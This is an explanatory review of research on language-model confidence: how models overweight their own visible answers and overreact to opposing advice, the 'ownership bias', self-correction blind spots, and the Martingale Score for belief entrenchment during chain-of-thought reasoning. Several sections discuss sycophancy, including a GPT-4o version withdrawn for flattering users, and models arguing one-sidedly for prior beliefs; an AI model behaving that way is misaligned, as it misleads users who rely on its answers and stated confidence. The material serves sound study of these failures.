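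Across all conditions, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it could not see its first answer and 13.1% when it could. Most of the gap comes from opposing advice, after which Gemma changed 85.0% of hidden answers but only 39.2% of visible ones. It never changed a visible answer when the advice was blank or agreed with it. The averages imply that it changed about 12% of hidden answers after blank advice, which is a baseline for how often its answers change because of randomness or small differences in the prompt.

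Seeing the answer also raised confidence by an average of 0.21 across conditions. The table below shows the final confidence minus the ideal observer's confidence for three models, so a positive number means too much confidence in the first answer.

| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Hidden | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| Blank | Shown | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
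| Agrees | Hidden | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Agrees | Shown | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| Opposes | Hidden | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Opposes | Shown | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.25 |

Gemma 3 12B gives the cleanest evidence because its confidence held steady, as it should, when its first answer was hidden and the advice was blank. In the same condition, GPT-4o's confidence fell by 0.15 even though it received no new information, and it changed 35.2% of its answers, compared with 0.7% when it could see them. Something about the second prompt seems to have caused these changes.

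In the bottom row, both Gemma models ended up close to the right confidence when they could see their answer and the adviser disagreed, but only because two errors offset each other. The boost from seeing the answer made up for an excessive reaction to the objection. In GPT-4o, the boost was too small to offset the reaction. It gave up 83.8% of its answers after an objection when they were visible, only slightly less than the 87.9% it gave up when they were hidden.

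OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, so the experimenters could only count how often it changed its answer. It changed 42.6% of its answers when they were hidden and 18.1% when they were visible, on 150 questions per condition. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model changed its answer more often after advice that agreed with it (47.2%) than after advice that disagreed (33.7%). It was apparently not following the advice, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of ownership.

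The pattern in Gemma 3 12B extended beyond questions about latitude. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Gemma's behaviour on four-option general-knowledge questions, with separate weights for its starting confidence, whether its answer was visible, and each kind of advice. Without refitting, the same statistical model predicted Gemma's confidence and changes of answer on school mathematics problems fairly closely.

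### How much weight does an objection get?

Gemma changed its answer more often when the adviser was more accurate, but it also switched when the adviser's accuracy was far too low to justify it. An ideal observer with confidence p in its answer should switch only if an opposing adviser's accuracy, a, is greater than p. This follows from Bayes' rule, because the other answer becomes more probable when (1 − p) × a exceeds p × (1 − a), which simplifies to a > p. For example, if the adviser is right 60% of the time, a model that is 65% confident should keep its answer.

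When its first answer was hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time if its confidence was below 0.77 for an adviser with 50% accuracy, 0.92 for one with 60%, and 0.96 for one with 70%. Above these thresholds, the switching rate dropped steeply. When the 50% adviser disagreed with an answer in which Gemma had a confidence of 0.7, Gemma usually switched, even though the prompt explained that 50% was random chance.

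Kumaran and colleagues also divided each change in confidence by the change an ideal observer would make. The average ratio was 2.58 for opposing advice and 1.095 for supporting advice, again with the first answer hidden. Gemma 3 27B was even more sensitive to opposing advice, with ratios of 3.40 and 1.26. The ratios for GPT-4o were 2.44 and 1.08.

These ratios apply to the earlier example, in which a model has chosen B with a confidence of 0.75 and the adviser is right 70% of the time. If the adviser says A, confidence in B should fall by 0.1875, to 0.5625. A fall 2.58 times as large takes it to about 0.27, so the model switches to A, and is fairly confident in it, when it should have kept B. If the adviser says B, confidence should rise by 0.125, to 0.875. A rise 1.095 times as large takes it to about 0.887, which is almost right. This is only an illustration, because the ratios are averages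 over many trials with different starting points and advisers, and a single trial may look different. The switch to A is consistent with the thresholds, though, since 0.75 is well below the 0.96 that Gemma needed to resist such an adviser.

People err in the opposite direction. In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, participants who saw a machine's prediction gave an average weight of 0.86 to their own prior estimate and 0.14 to the machine's. Earlier research had found a similar "egocentric" discounting of advice from other people. These forecasters knew their earlier estimates, so comparing them with Gemma when its answer was hidden is a little unfair. But Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight when it could see its answer. Kumaran and colleagues calculated a ratio of 2.0 after subtracting the average confidence boost from seeing the answer. The subtraction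 assumes that the effects of seeing the answer and receiving advice add together, which is doubtful when confidence is close to its maximum, so this ratio is less reliable than the 2.58.

### Could it be copying or anchoring?

A model might keep an answer it can see for reasons unrelated to who gave it. Kumaran and colleagues tested three possible reasons in separate experiments.

The simplest explanation is that Gemma copies the letter from its first turn without reconsidering the question. To test this, the researchers asked Gemma which of two two-digit numbers was even, which it could always answer correctly, and then inserted the wrong answer as if Gemma had given it. Gemma changed 74.5% of these wrong answers, averaged over all kinds of advice, compared with 8.8% of its real ones, so it was reading the question as well as the answer. However, the question was very easy, and Gemma still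 kept about a quarter of the wrong answers. It may have relied more on copying when it was unsure of a latitude.

Another possibility is that models trust text in the prompt over facts stored in their weights. In the main experiment, the first answer was in the prompt, while Gemma had to recall the latitude from training. To put the facts in the prompt too, the researchers invented cities with four-letter names and listed 400 of them with their latitudes. Gemma's accuracy was 76.0%, about the same as before. It changed 33.2% of hidden answers and 17.2% of visible ones, so it still favored visible answers. The paper's main text says this effect did not differ significantly from the original, but a figure caption says it was significantly smaller. The raw gap was 16 percentage points, compared with 19 in the main experiment.

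The remaining possibility is anchoring. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size and unknown accuracy, Gemma changed 33.2% of the visible answers and 31.3% of the hidden ones. The difference was not statistically significant.

This last result is the experiment's best evidence that ownership matters. It is also stronger evidence against copying than the test with even numbers, because Gemma could still copy the letter and the questions were as hard as before. But changing the label could also have changed how reliable the answer seemed, because Gemma might have some information about its own reliability, while the prompt described the other model's accuracy as unknown. A control that described the other model as equally accurate to Gemma would have separated the effect of ownership from that of presumed reliability.

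### The same answer in the user's turn

Chat models receive a conversation as a sequence of turns, with labels that show which words are the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used these labels to vary the apparent source of an answer. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam benchmark covering 57 subjects, and put an answer either in the assistant's turn, as though the model had given it, or in the user's turn with the question. The model then rated the answer. They tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion).

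Confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, for every model and on every measure. The average rise was 0.158 for P(True), 0.181 for a stated percentage, and 0.268 for a choice among seven labels from "very low" to "very high". The rise varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B's stated percentages rose by only 0.015, while Qwen3 30B's rose by 0.354 and its labels by 0.461.

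Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues inserted all four options for each question, one at a time, so at least three of them were answers the model would not have picked. A model's confidence in an answer still rose when the answer appeared in the model's own turn. This makes "choice-supportive bias" a slightly awkward name for the effect, which the researchers call "ownership bias" instead. Testing all four options also helps show whether the confidence makes sense. Only one option can be right, so confidence in the four should add up to 100%. The average totals ranged from about 135% to 243% with the answers in the user's turn and from 198% to 315% with them in the assistant's turn, depending on how the researchers measured confidence.

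This seems to conflict with the test on even numbers, in which Gemma usually rejected answers falsely attributed to it, but the difficulty of the questions probably explains the difference. A model can easily tell that 37 is odd without a record of what it supposedly said, whereas on a hard exam question that record may determine its answer. The two experiments also measure different things, since a model's confidence in a wrong answer can rise from 0.05 to 0.4 while it still prefers another option.

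The prompts differed in more than the position of the answer. In the assistant version, the first message asked the model to answer the question, and a later one asked how confident it was that "your answer" was correct. In the user version, the message presented a question "(with answer)" and asked about "the answer". The label on the turn, the word "your" and the extra exchange could each have contributed to the result. Because models are sensitive to a prompt's wording, these differences matter for explaining the result. They matter less for describing what happens in an ordinary chat, where all three occur together.

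The rises also appeared on other tasks, averaging 0.101 to 0.195 on school mathematics, 0.080 to 0.109 on questions about common misconceptions, and 0.075 to 0.196 on MMLU questions without answer options. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, had rises of 0.076, 0.112 and 0.222 on the original questions for the three readings.

How confidence is measured affects what these rises mean. Kumaran found that verbal confidence partly tracks how likely a model is to stand by an answer, and a model is plausibly more likely to stand by an answer it appears to have already given. That could help explain why the labels rose more than P(True) on MMLU. But the token probabilities of the options also rose in the two-turn experiment, so the effect isn't limited to self-reported confidence.

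### A simple remedy

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore propose presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking how confident the model is in it. This needs no training or access to the model's weights. On MMLU, it reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.29 to 0.19 for P(True), from 0.61 to 0.43 for percentages, and from 0.50 to 0.24 for labels. The average Brier score also fell in all three cases. This method addresses only part of the problem, since post-training worsened calibration more than the chat layout did in these experiments.

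The improvement on MMLU is less impressive than it looks, because three out of every four rated answers were wrong. Perfectly calibrated confidence would average 0.25, but the models averaged about 0.50 to 0.79 in the assistant's turn, so almost anything that lowered their confidence would have improved the scores. Users normally want to know about the answer the model gave, which is right much more often than a quarter of the time, so there is less overconfidence to remove.

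The other tasks partly answer this objection. In them, the models rated a single answer to each question, and presenting it as the user's still improved calibration. On the mathematics problems, this lowered the average ECE by 0.142 for P(True), 0.080 for percentages and 0.139 for labels. But some models gained almost nothing, such as Qwen3 30B, for which all three improvements were about 0.01 or less.

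ECE and the Brier score both improve when an overconfident model becomes less confident in all its answers, so better scores do not show that the model has become better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, which AUROC would have measured. Rescaling the confidence values, as temperature scaling does for token probabilities, might achieve much of the same gain, but it requires a set of questions with known answers, and the change of turn does not. Someone using a chatbot without such a set can take the easy precaution of asking about the answer in a new conversation, as if it came from elsewhere.

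### Errors in the model's own text

Models also correct fewer mistakes when the mistakes appear to be their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested models on the same errors in their own output and in text from an outside source. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they had the knowledge to catch. The rate was lower for two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku (52.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (41.4%).

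*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89.3% in the fourteen open models. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. This is hard to explain if the blind spot comes from models placing a high value on their own answers, because "Wait" gives no argument against the answer and doesn't change who wrote it. The word does begin a correction, and the models may simply be unlikely to produce such a word after their own text. They used 179.5% more correction markers in response to external errors than to their own on one set of mathematics problems, and 73.6% more on another.

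Something similar could be happening with confidence. In most dialogue, someone who says "My answer is b" then says things that fit with b. A model that has learned to continue dialogue plausibly would therefore assign more probability to b in its next turn, and more to "very high" when asked about its confidence. The data from Kumaran and colleagues show that models are self-consistent, but not that they have a drive for self-consistency, as the researchers describe it.

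### Is a model's own answer good evidence?

A more charitable interpretation is that trusting one's earlier answer is reasonable. An accountant who finds her own total from last year at the bottom of a page has good grounds to believe it without repeating the sum, because the total is evidence of work she no longer remembers. Kumaran and colleagues mention a related idea from research on metacognition (people's judgements about their own thinking), which is that people use their choices as a stand-in for the evidence behind them.

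They also draw a parallel with a perceptual experiment in which people watched a field of moving dots, judged which side of a reference direction the motion lay on, and then estimated its exact direction. The estimates leaned towards the side already chosen. One model assumes that people commit to their choice and stop tracking the alternatives. This loses some accuracy, but it saves effort and keeps later decisions consistent with earlier ones.

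The argument from forgotten work is weak for Gemma. It gave its first answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, and it had the same question and the same weights in the second turn, so whatever went into the first answer was available again. The first answer could add a little information, because Gemma's judgement varies slightly with the wording of a prompt and combining two readings is more reliable than using one. The two readings were far from independent, but even if the first answer had come from an entirely independent source that is right 75% of the time, it should have raised a starting confidence of 0.75 only to 0.90. That gain of 0.15 is smaller than the observed 0.21.

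There is a stronger case for o1-preview keeping a visible answer, because it reasons before it answers. The second prompt included its answer but not its reasoning, so the answer could reflect work the model could no longer see. Its greater tendency to keep visible answers may therefore be partly justified, but there is no way to calculate by how much without confidence readings.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models make the same kind of inference, assuming that if they produced an answer, they must have been confident in it. The models had not produced most of the answers in the experiment, and could in principle have noticed this by comparing each answer with the one they would have given. The confidence totals above 100% suggest that they did not make this comparison very well in either turn, and less well when the answer appeared to be theirs.

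### Stubbornness, sycophancy and confirmation bias

Kumaran and colleagues reject confirmation bias as the explanation when a model keeps its answer despite objections, mainly because models give too much weight to opposing advice. That reason is hard to dispute, but their evidence on supporting advice is weaker. They acknowledged that a ceiling on confidence affects the results when the model can see its answer, but it also limits the ratios of actual to ideal change when the answer is hidden. In the example with a starting confidence of 0.75 and an adviser who is right 70% of the time, agreement can raise confidence by at most 0.25, twice the ideal change, while disagreement can lower it by up to 0.75, four times the ideal change. With a 90% adviser, the limits are about 1.2 and 1.5 times the ideal change, and with a 100% adviser both are 1. The average ratio of 1.095 for agreement may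 therefore understate how much models overweight supporting advice.

Kumaran and colleagues also use the difference between the two ratios to distinguish Gemma's behaviour from the symmetrical pattern of sycophancy. A more recent result makes that argument less convincing. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how twelve models combine their own initial probabilities with an answer suggested by a tool, a user or another source. In a simplified form for two options, their rule is

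final log odds = w × initial log odds + effect of the evidence,

where the log odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). An ideal observer has w = 1, so its initial opinion counts in full. On arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis measured values of w between 0.20 and 0.65. The models discounted what they had already worked out as soon as an outside answer arrived.

Suppose a model with w = 0.4 starts with a confidence of 0.75, and advice raises its log odds by 1.5 if the adviser agrees and lowers them by 1.5 if the adviser disagrees. The ideal shift for a 70% adviser is 0.85, so this model overweights agreement and disagreement equally. The discount reduces the initial log odds from 1.10 to 0.44. Disagreement then lowers them to −1.06, a confidence of 0.26, while agreement raises them to 1.94, a confidence of 0.87. These confidences are very close to the 0.27 and 0.887 obtained above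 from Gemma's ratios.

So a model that overreacts equally to agreement and disagreement, and partly discounts its first opinion, can look especially sensitive to criticism. The two errors nearly cancel when the adviser agrees and add up when the adviser disagrees. The values here are illustrative, not fitted to Gemma's data. Gemma also kept its confidence when the advice was blank, so if it does discount its first opinion, it would have to be reacting to the advice. Still, the asymmetry in the ratios alone does not rule out sycophancy.

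The boost from a visible answer shows that sycophancy cannot be the whole explanation, since nobody had expressed an opinion for Gemma to agree with. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly argue that a sycophantic model should have more confidence in the user's answers than in its own, and they found the opposite. But their prompt was a poor test of this, because the user only supplied a question with an answer attached and never claimed to believe the answer.

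Kawada and Kellis also found behaviour that resembles confirmation bias. Models accepted a suggested answer more readily if they had already given it a high probability, even when it was wrong. For example, the correct answer to 4 × 28 + 15 is 127. A model prone to answering 137 is more likely to accept 137 from a faulty calculator than an equally wrong answer it would not have considered. An ideal observer would also end up more confident in an answer it already favoured, so the preference alone is not a bias. Since w was below 1, the models relied on their initial opinions less than Bayes' rule requires. Even so, an adviser that makes the same mistakes as the model can easily persuade it, which is a danger in practice.

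### Does the effect persist in newer models?

The two-turn experiment used models from 2024 and early 2025, and the newest model in either main experiment is GPT-5.2. Results on newer models come from studies with different designs, so they can support some of the findings but do not replicate them.

In Kumaran's experiments on abstention, which included Gemma 4 31B, the four models that answered without reasoning declined to commit to between 6% and 83% of their earlier answers, depending on the model and the questions. Models can evidently back away from an answer that they treat as their own, at least when the alternative is to give no answer. In the two-turn experiment, the only alternative was the option that Gemma had already rejected. A fair test of stubbornness in a newer model would let it either switch to the rejected option or give no answer.

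How much weight models give to advice also depends on who supposedly gave it. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) gave models conflicting advice from a human and another language model. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the models changed the answers they had given without advice 7.12% of the time when the prompt called the human an expert, and 4.08% of the time when it called the human a friend. When the human was a friend, the changed answers usually matched the other language model's advice. These rates are far below Gemma's 85%, but the two advisers always contradicted each other, so much of their influence may have cancelled out. Gemma had a single adviser with a stated accuracy and, supposedly, the same training data.

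Newer versions of a model can respond to advisers quite differently. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) tested models' trust in human experts and algorithms in mid-2024, then repeated the experiments in January 2026 with newer models from the same families. The newer models were better at betting on the adviser with the stronger record. Their bets still favored algorithms, but by less than before, and the preference was only borderline significant. When asked directly, however, they rated the algorithm above the human more often than the older models had. The ratio for Gemma's successors could therefore be quite different from Gemma's 2.58, and it is hard to guess whether it would be higher or lower.

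## Does reasoning harden a model's first opinion?

Models often abandon their first opinion too easily when they receive outside advice, but reasoning alone might make them hold on to it more firmly. Many models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model could fill those steps with arguments for the answer it already favored.

He and colleagues looked for this by comparing earlier and later opinions across many questions, since a single example rarely settles it.

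### How the Martingale Score works

The test relies on the rule from the adviser example, that someone who updates correctly cannot expect to end up more confident. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, because a martingale is a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value.

Let b be the prior, and let Δb be the posterior minus the prior. The property is then

E[Δb | b = p] = 0 for every p.

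In words, the changes average zero across the questions where the prior was 0.2, and likewise across those where it was 0.8. Individual beliefs can still move a long way, and the size of a change can be predictable, but not its direction.

To test for this, He and colleagues fit a straight line to the changes:

Δb = β₁ × b + β₀ + error.

The slope, β₁, is the Martingale Score. The usual method of fitting a line, least squares, gives

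β₁ = Cov(Δb, b) / Var(b).

The variance, Var(b), measures how much the priors differ between questions. The covariance, Cov(Δb, b), measures whether higher priors go with larger upward changes, and equals E[Δb × b] − E[Δb] × E[b]. If the martingale property holds, E[Δb] is zero, because the changes average zero at every prior. E[Δb × b] is also zero, because the product averages p × 0 among questions with a prior of p. The covariance and the slope are therefore both zero.

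Suppose a model's beliefs on four questions start at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and end at 0.14, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.86. The changes are −0.06, −0.02, 0.02 and 0.06, and the starting beliefs differ from their mean, 0.5, by −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The products of each change and its matching difference add up to 0.04, and the squared differences add up to 0.20, so the slope is 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2. The intercept, β₀, is −0.1, so the line is Δb = 0.2 × (b − 0.5), where b is the starting belief and Δb is the change. Every belief moved a fifth further from 0.5, and the line predicts all four changes exactly from the starting beliefs.

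He et al. call a positive slope belief entrenchment. A negative slope means that a model tends to back away from its initial beliefs, as it would if it overreacted to each new consideration.

### Scores on forecasts, opinions and paper reviews

The experiments, published in December 2025, covered forecasting, questions about values, and paper reviews. The forecasting questions came from Metaculus and Polymarket, where people predict future events. The questions about values came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. For paper reviews, the model played an area chair at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and decided whether to accept a submission after seeing its abstract and reviews.

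The main tests used GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model had no system prompt, a prompt to be critical of its prior opinions, or a "prior-conforming" prompt to give only arguments for its existing belief. It either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. A judge, usually GPT-4o, then read the steps and assigned a probability after each one.

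Chain-of-thought scores were positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and task, and 48 of those were statistically distinguishable from zero. The table shows the means He and colleagues reported for chain of thought and averages of their individual scores for debate.

| Task | Chain of thought: mean | Chain of thought: positive scores | Debate: mean | Debate: positive scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
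| Forecasting | 0.037 | 18 of 18 | −0.010 | 6 of 18 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.103 | 18 of 18 | 0.072 | 17 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 15 of 18 | 0.143 | 18 of 18 |

The paper-review mean of 0.086 matches the average of the scores without their minus signs. With the signs kept, the mean is 0.057.

Each of these slopes describes a single reasoning step, so even small ones can add up. If a slope of 0.103 applied at every step and pushed beliefs away from 0.5, a belief of 0.6 would reach about 0.77 after ten steps. With the forecasting slope of 0.037, it would reach about 0.64.

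DeepSeek R1 scored noticeably lower than the other five models, which all had similar scores. R1 is the only one of the six whose developers trained it with reinforcement learning to reason at length, but one model is not enough to show that this training lowered the score. He and colleagues leave a systematic study of such models to future work. They also ran a few tests on the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025 for being sycophantic. It scored 0.070 on r/ChangeMyView with no system prompt, compared with 0.067 for the later version. The prompts differed somewhat, but the similar scores suggest that agreeing with users and hardening one's own opinion are separate problems.

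Asking for critical thinking barely helped, lowering the average score from 0.075 with no prompt to 0.072. The prior-conforming prompt raised it slightly, to 0.082, mostly because of its effect on forecasting.

Debate produced less entrenchment than chain of thought on forecasts and opinions, and only 15 of its 54 scores were both positive and statistically significant. He and colleagues conclude from a regression across all their data that debate reduces entrenchment. The paper reviews don't clearly show this, since their mean score was higher for debate than for chain of thought. These scores come from an observer's view of the disputed question, which is different from debaters' estimates of their own odds of winning.

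### Whose belief does the judge report?

The judge, GPT-4o, was instructed to give an initial probability before reading any steps, and then its own probability after each step, "according to your assessment as an independent third-party observer". So the prior in the regression is partly GPT-4o's opinion of the question, whichever model wrote the reasoning.

He and colleagues defend this by arguing that models' own confidence reports are unreliable and that users form their impressions from the text. But it makes a positive score ambiguous, because Llama may have argued towards its own first opinion, or GPT-4o may have read Llama's arguments in a way that favoured GPT-4o's first opinion. Other judges broadly agreed with GPT-4o, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.78 for three models and 0.88 and 0.72 for two people who each rated about 20 questions. This agreement makes a bias peculiar to GPT-4o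 less likely, but it doesn't rule out a bias that the judges share.

The judge also received all the steps at once. It was supposed to rate each step using only the text up to that point, but knowing the ending could influence its earlier ratings. Suppose two beliefs start at 0.4, and one falls to 0.3 while the other rises to 0.5. Two more start at 0.6, and one falls to 0.5 while the other rises to 0.7. The starting belief doesn't predict the change, so the slope is zero. But if the judge's ratings of the starting beliefs shift a tenth of the way towards the endings, it records 0.39, 0.41, 0.59 and 0.61, and the slope becomes 0.09.

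A small amount of hindsight could therefore produce scores as large as many of those in the table. Agreement between the human and model judges doesn't rule this out, because both did the same task. Showing the judge one step at a time would be an easy way to remove the problem.

In paper review, the prior-conforming prompt gave negative scores of −0.086 for GPT-4o, −0.149 for DeepSeek V3 and −0.025 for Llama 4 Scout, although the last was not statistically significant. Negative scores make a model appear open-minded, which is odd when the prompt tells it to argue for its prior. These scores may be another result of using an outside judge.

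One possible explanation is that the models tended to argue for the same verdict whatever the judge first thought. For example, if one-sided reviews move every initial rating b a tenth of the way towards 0.9, the change is 0.1 × (0.9 − b), so the slope of the change against b is −0.1. Very biased reasoning can therefore get a negative score if the bias points in the same direction on every question.

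### Random errors push the score down

A judge's random errors distort the slope even if the judge is impartial. If a belief stays at 0.60 but the judge first records it as 0.65 and then correctly as 0.60, the belief appears to fall by 0.05. It appears to rise if the first reading is 0.55. Either way, the belief appears to retreat from its first recorded value.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, worked out the size of this effect. If the true beliefs have variance V and independent errors in the readings have variance σ², a rational reasoner's expected slope in a large sample is

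−σ² / (V + σ²).

If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors have one of 0.05, this is −0.0025 / 0.0425, or about −0.06. In a simulation, a perfectly rational agent had an average score of −0.035 when its beliefs were measured with noise.

To correct this, Akke and colleagues use the belief from one step earlier. Their formula is

Cov(Δbₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁),

where Δbₜ is the change from step t to step t + 1. The error in the earlier reading does not appear in either of the later ones, so on average it adds nothing to either covariance. The simulated agent's corrected score was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero.

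Random error would therefore hide entrenchment in the results of He and colleagues rather than create it. The size of the effect is hard to estimate because the correction assumes that errors at different steps are unrelated, and a judge that rates a whole chain of reasoning in one pass may well rate every step too high or every step too low. An error that is the same at every step cancels out of Δb and only pulls the slope towards zero.

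### Hardening is sometimes justified

A positive slope can also come from an overly cautious first statement. Suppose a model has good grounds for a confidence of t, but its first statement is shrunk 20% towards 0.5, perhaps because it has learned to begin with a balanced view. It states s = 0.5 + 0.8 × (t − 0.5). Its reasoning then removes the shrinkage and it ends at t. The change is

t − s = 0.2 × (t − 0.5) = 0.25 × (s − 0.5),

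so the Martingale Score is 0.25, well above most of the scores that He and colleagues measured. Yet the reasoning has treated no evidence unfairly, and it has improved the model's accuracy. On questions where t is 0.9, the first statement is 0.82. If 90% of the events then happen, the Brier score improves from 0.0964 to 0.09.

The theory behind the score still holds here. A rational reasoner can't predict which way its own belief will move, but an outsider who knows that its first statements are too cautious can. For the slope to be zero across real questions, the model's stated priors must be calibrated, and the model must update them rationally.

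The forecasting questions have known outcomes, which can be used to check whether the hardening is justified. An analyst can code each outcome as 0 or 1, subtract the prior, and fit a line to that difference instead of to the model's own change. Calibrated priors give a slope of zero. In the example with 20% shrinkage, the outcomes would give the same slope as the reasoning, 0.25, so the hardening would be fully justified. A larger slope for the reasoning than for the outcomes would indicate real entrenchment.

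Whether beliefs become more extreme also depends on the intercept. In the first worked example, the fitted line crossed zero at 0.5, so beliefs on both sides became more extreme. If it had crossed at 0.9 with the same slope of 0.2, beliefs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would have become 0.06, 0.30, 0.54 and 0.78. The model would have become less sure of yes in the two cases where it had leaned that way, 0.6 and 0.8. A positive slope only means that higher priors go with more positive or less negative changes. Showing that beliefs moved "in favour of the prior" in the ordinary sense also requires the intercept, which He and colleagues' table of scores leaves out.

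### Does a higher score mean worse forecasts?

He et al. do offer evidence that entrenchment makes forecasts less accurate. They compared the Martingale Score and Brier score of each setup, meaning one model with one prompt and one way of reasoning on more than 100 questions from one task. Setups with Martingale Scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. For chain-of-thought forecasting, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, which is what a forecaster gets by answering 0.5 every time. A Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score above 0.25, which is worse.

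The relationship held when He and colleagues controlled for task, model, prompt and way of reasoning. This is evidence against the idea that positive scores come only from overcautious first estimates, since correcting excess caution should improve forecasts. But the comparison used the absolute value of the score, which treats overreaction and entrenchment as equally bad. It also compared whole setups, so a model's general weakness at forecasting could explain both its poor updating and its poor forecasts. He and colleagues describe the link as causal, which this design can't support. They acknowledge that they did not show the link for paper review, where they suspect that acceptance decisions are too noisy.

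However, where the right answer was known, the models' updates had a small tendency to move towards it, except under the prior-conforming prompt. Chain of thought seems to have helped a little on average, even though later beliefs were predictable from earlier ones. Either overly cautious first statements or useful but somewhat one-sided reasoning would produce that combination.

### Confidence before the reasoning begins

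A more direct way to study first opinions is to measure them before the model writes anything. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this in June 2025 with Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B on multiple-choice questions. They took the probability that a model gives each option without reasoning as its initial belief. To measure the strength of that belief, they used entropy, which is high when probability is spread evenly:

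H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n.

Dividing by log n puts every question on a scale from 0 to 1. With four equally likely options, H is 1. If one option has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, H is about 0.12.

A model might reinforce its first opinion by writing one-sided reasoning, or by writing balanced reasoning and then ignoring it when choosing an answer. To tell these apart, Wan and colleagues asked four more advanced models which answer each piece of reasoning supported, and took the majority vote. They could then compare that answer with the model's first choice and its final one.

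The detailed analysis covers Mistral on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. When Mistral's initial belief was strong, its reasoning was shorter, concentrated on one answer, and gave fewer grounds for rejecting the others. The reasoning was also more likely to support its first choice. When Mistral was confidently wrong, most of its errors occurred because its reasoning supported the wrong answer and it followed that reasoning.

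The second place also showed signs of bias, as the relevance, explicitness and completeness of the reasoning had less influence on Mistral's answer when its initial belief was strong. This leaves little chance of correcting a confident mistake, though it would be sensible if the first answer was already well supported.

Wan and colleagues also gave each model reasoning written by another model. They kept only the questions where this reasoning was enough to reach an answer and that answer differed from the first choice of the model reading it. The table shows how often that model accepted the other model's answer.

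| Questions | Author of the reasoning | Reader | Reader's belief strong | Middling | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral | OLMo2 | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo2 | Mistral | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | Mistral | OLMo2 | 42% | 43% | 57% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | OLMo2 | Mistral | 38% | 57% | 70% |

The reader did not write the reasoning, so a one-sided search for arguments by the reader can't explain the result. However, a rational reader with a strong belief should also be harder to persuade. If an argument favours another answer by four to one, Bayes' rule lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.83, so the reader should keep its answer. It lowers a confidence of 0.60 to 0.27, so the reader should switch. The table would be evidence of bias if the confident readers kept their answers more often than their accuracy warranted, but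 resistance alone doesn't show that they did.

The rest of the study has the same problem. Wan and colleagues found correlations between initial confidence and later reasoning, but they did not change the confidence and observe the effect. Shorter, more focused reasoning is a sensible response to an easy question, and a model's confident answers are usually right more often than its less confident ones.

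They also argue that confirmation bias explains why chain of thought helps more with mathematics than with common sense, where the right answer depends more on interpretation and prior knowledge. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, reasoning raised Mistral's accuracy from 22% to 34% and OLMo2's from 24% to 53%. On CommonsenseQA, Mistral's accuracy fell from 71% to 69%. But the models' direct answers to the algebra problems were mostly wrong, so reasoning had much more room to improve accuracy there.

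A better comparison uses StrategyQA, whose questions each require several facts, with and without those facts in the prompt. Supplying the facts should reduce biased recall. With the facts supplied, the improvement from reasoning grew from 3.5 to 7.4 percentage points for Mistral and from 2.6 to 5.7 for Llama3, as the bias explanation predicts, but shrank from 3.5 to 2.6 for OLMo2.

### Answering the same question repeatedly

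A model may also change its beliefs in response to its own answers, without any reasoning in between. The test for this goes back to Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*. In-context learning means picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt. Falck and colleagues used series in which order makes no difference, such as the results of coin tosses. If a model has seen n results, its prediction for the next one should match its average prediction for a later one:

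P(next result = z | first n results) = P(result n + k = z | first n results).

To reach result n + k, the model generates the results in between and adds them to its prompt. Because it generated them itself, they contain no new information about the coin. If they change its prediction on average, the model is treating its own output as evidence.

Falck and colleagues ran this test on models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4. Given 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 failed in two of three cases. Failures were more common when the models generated 100. In a test with continuous numbers, every model shown except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025) disputes how much these failures imply.

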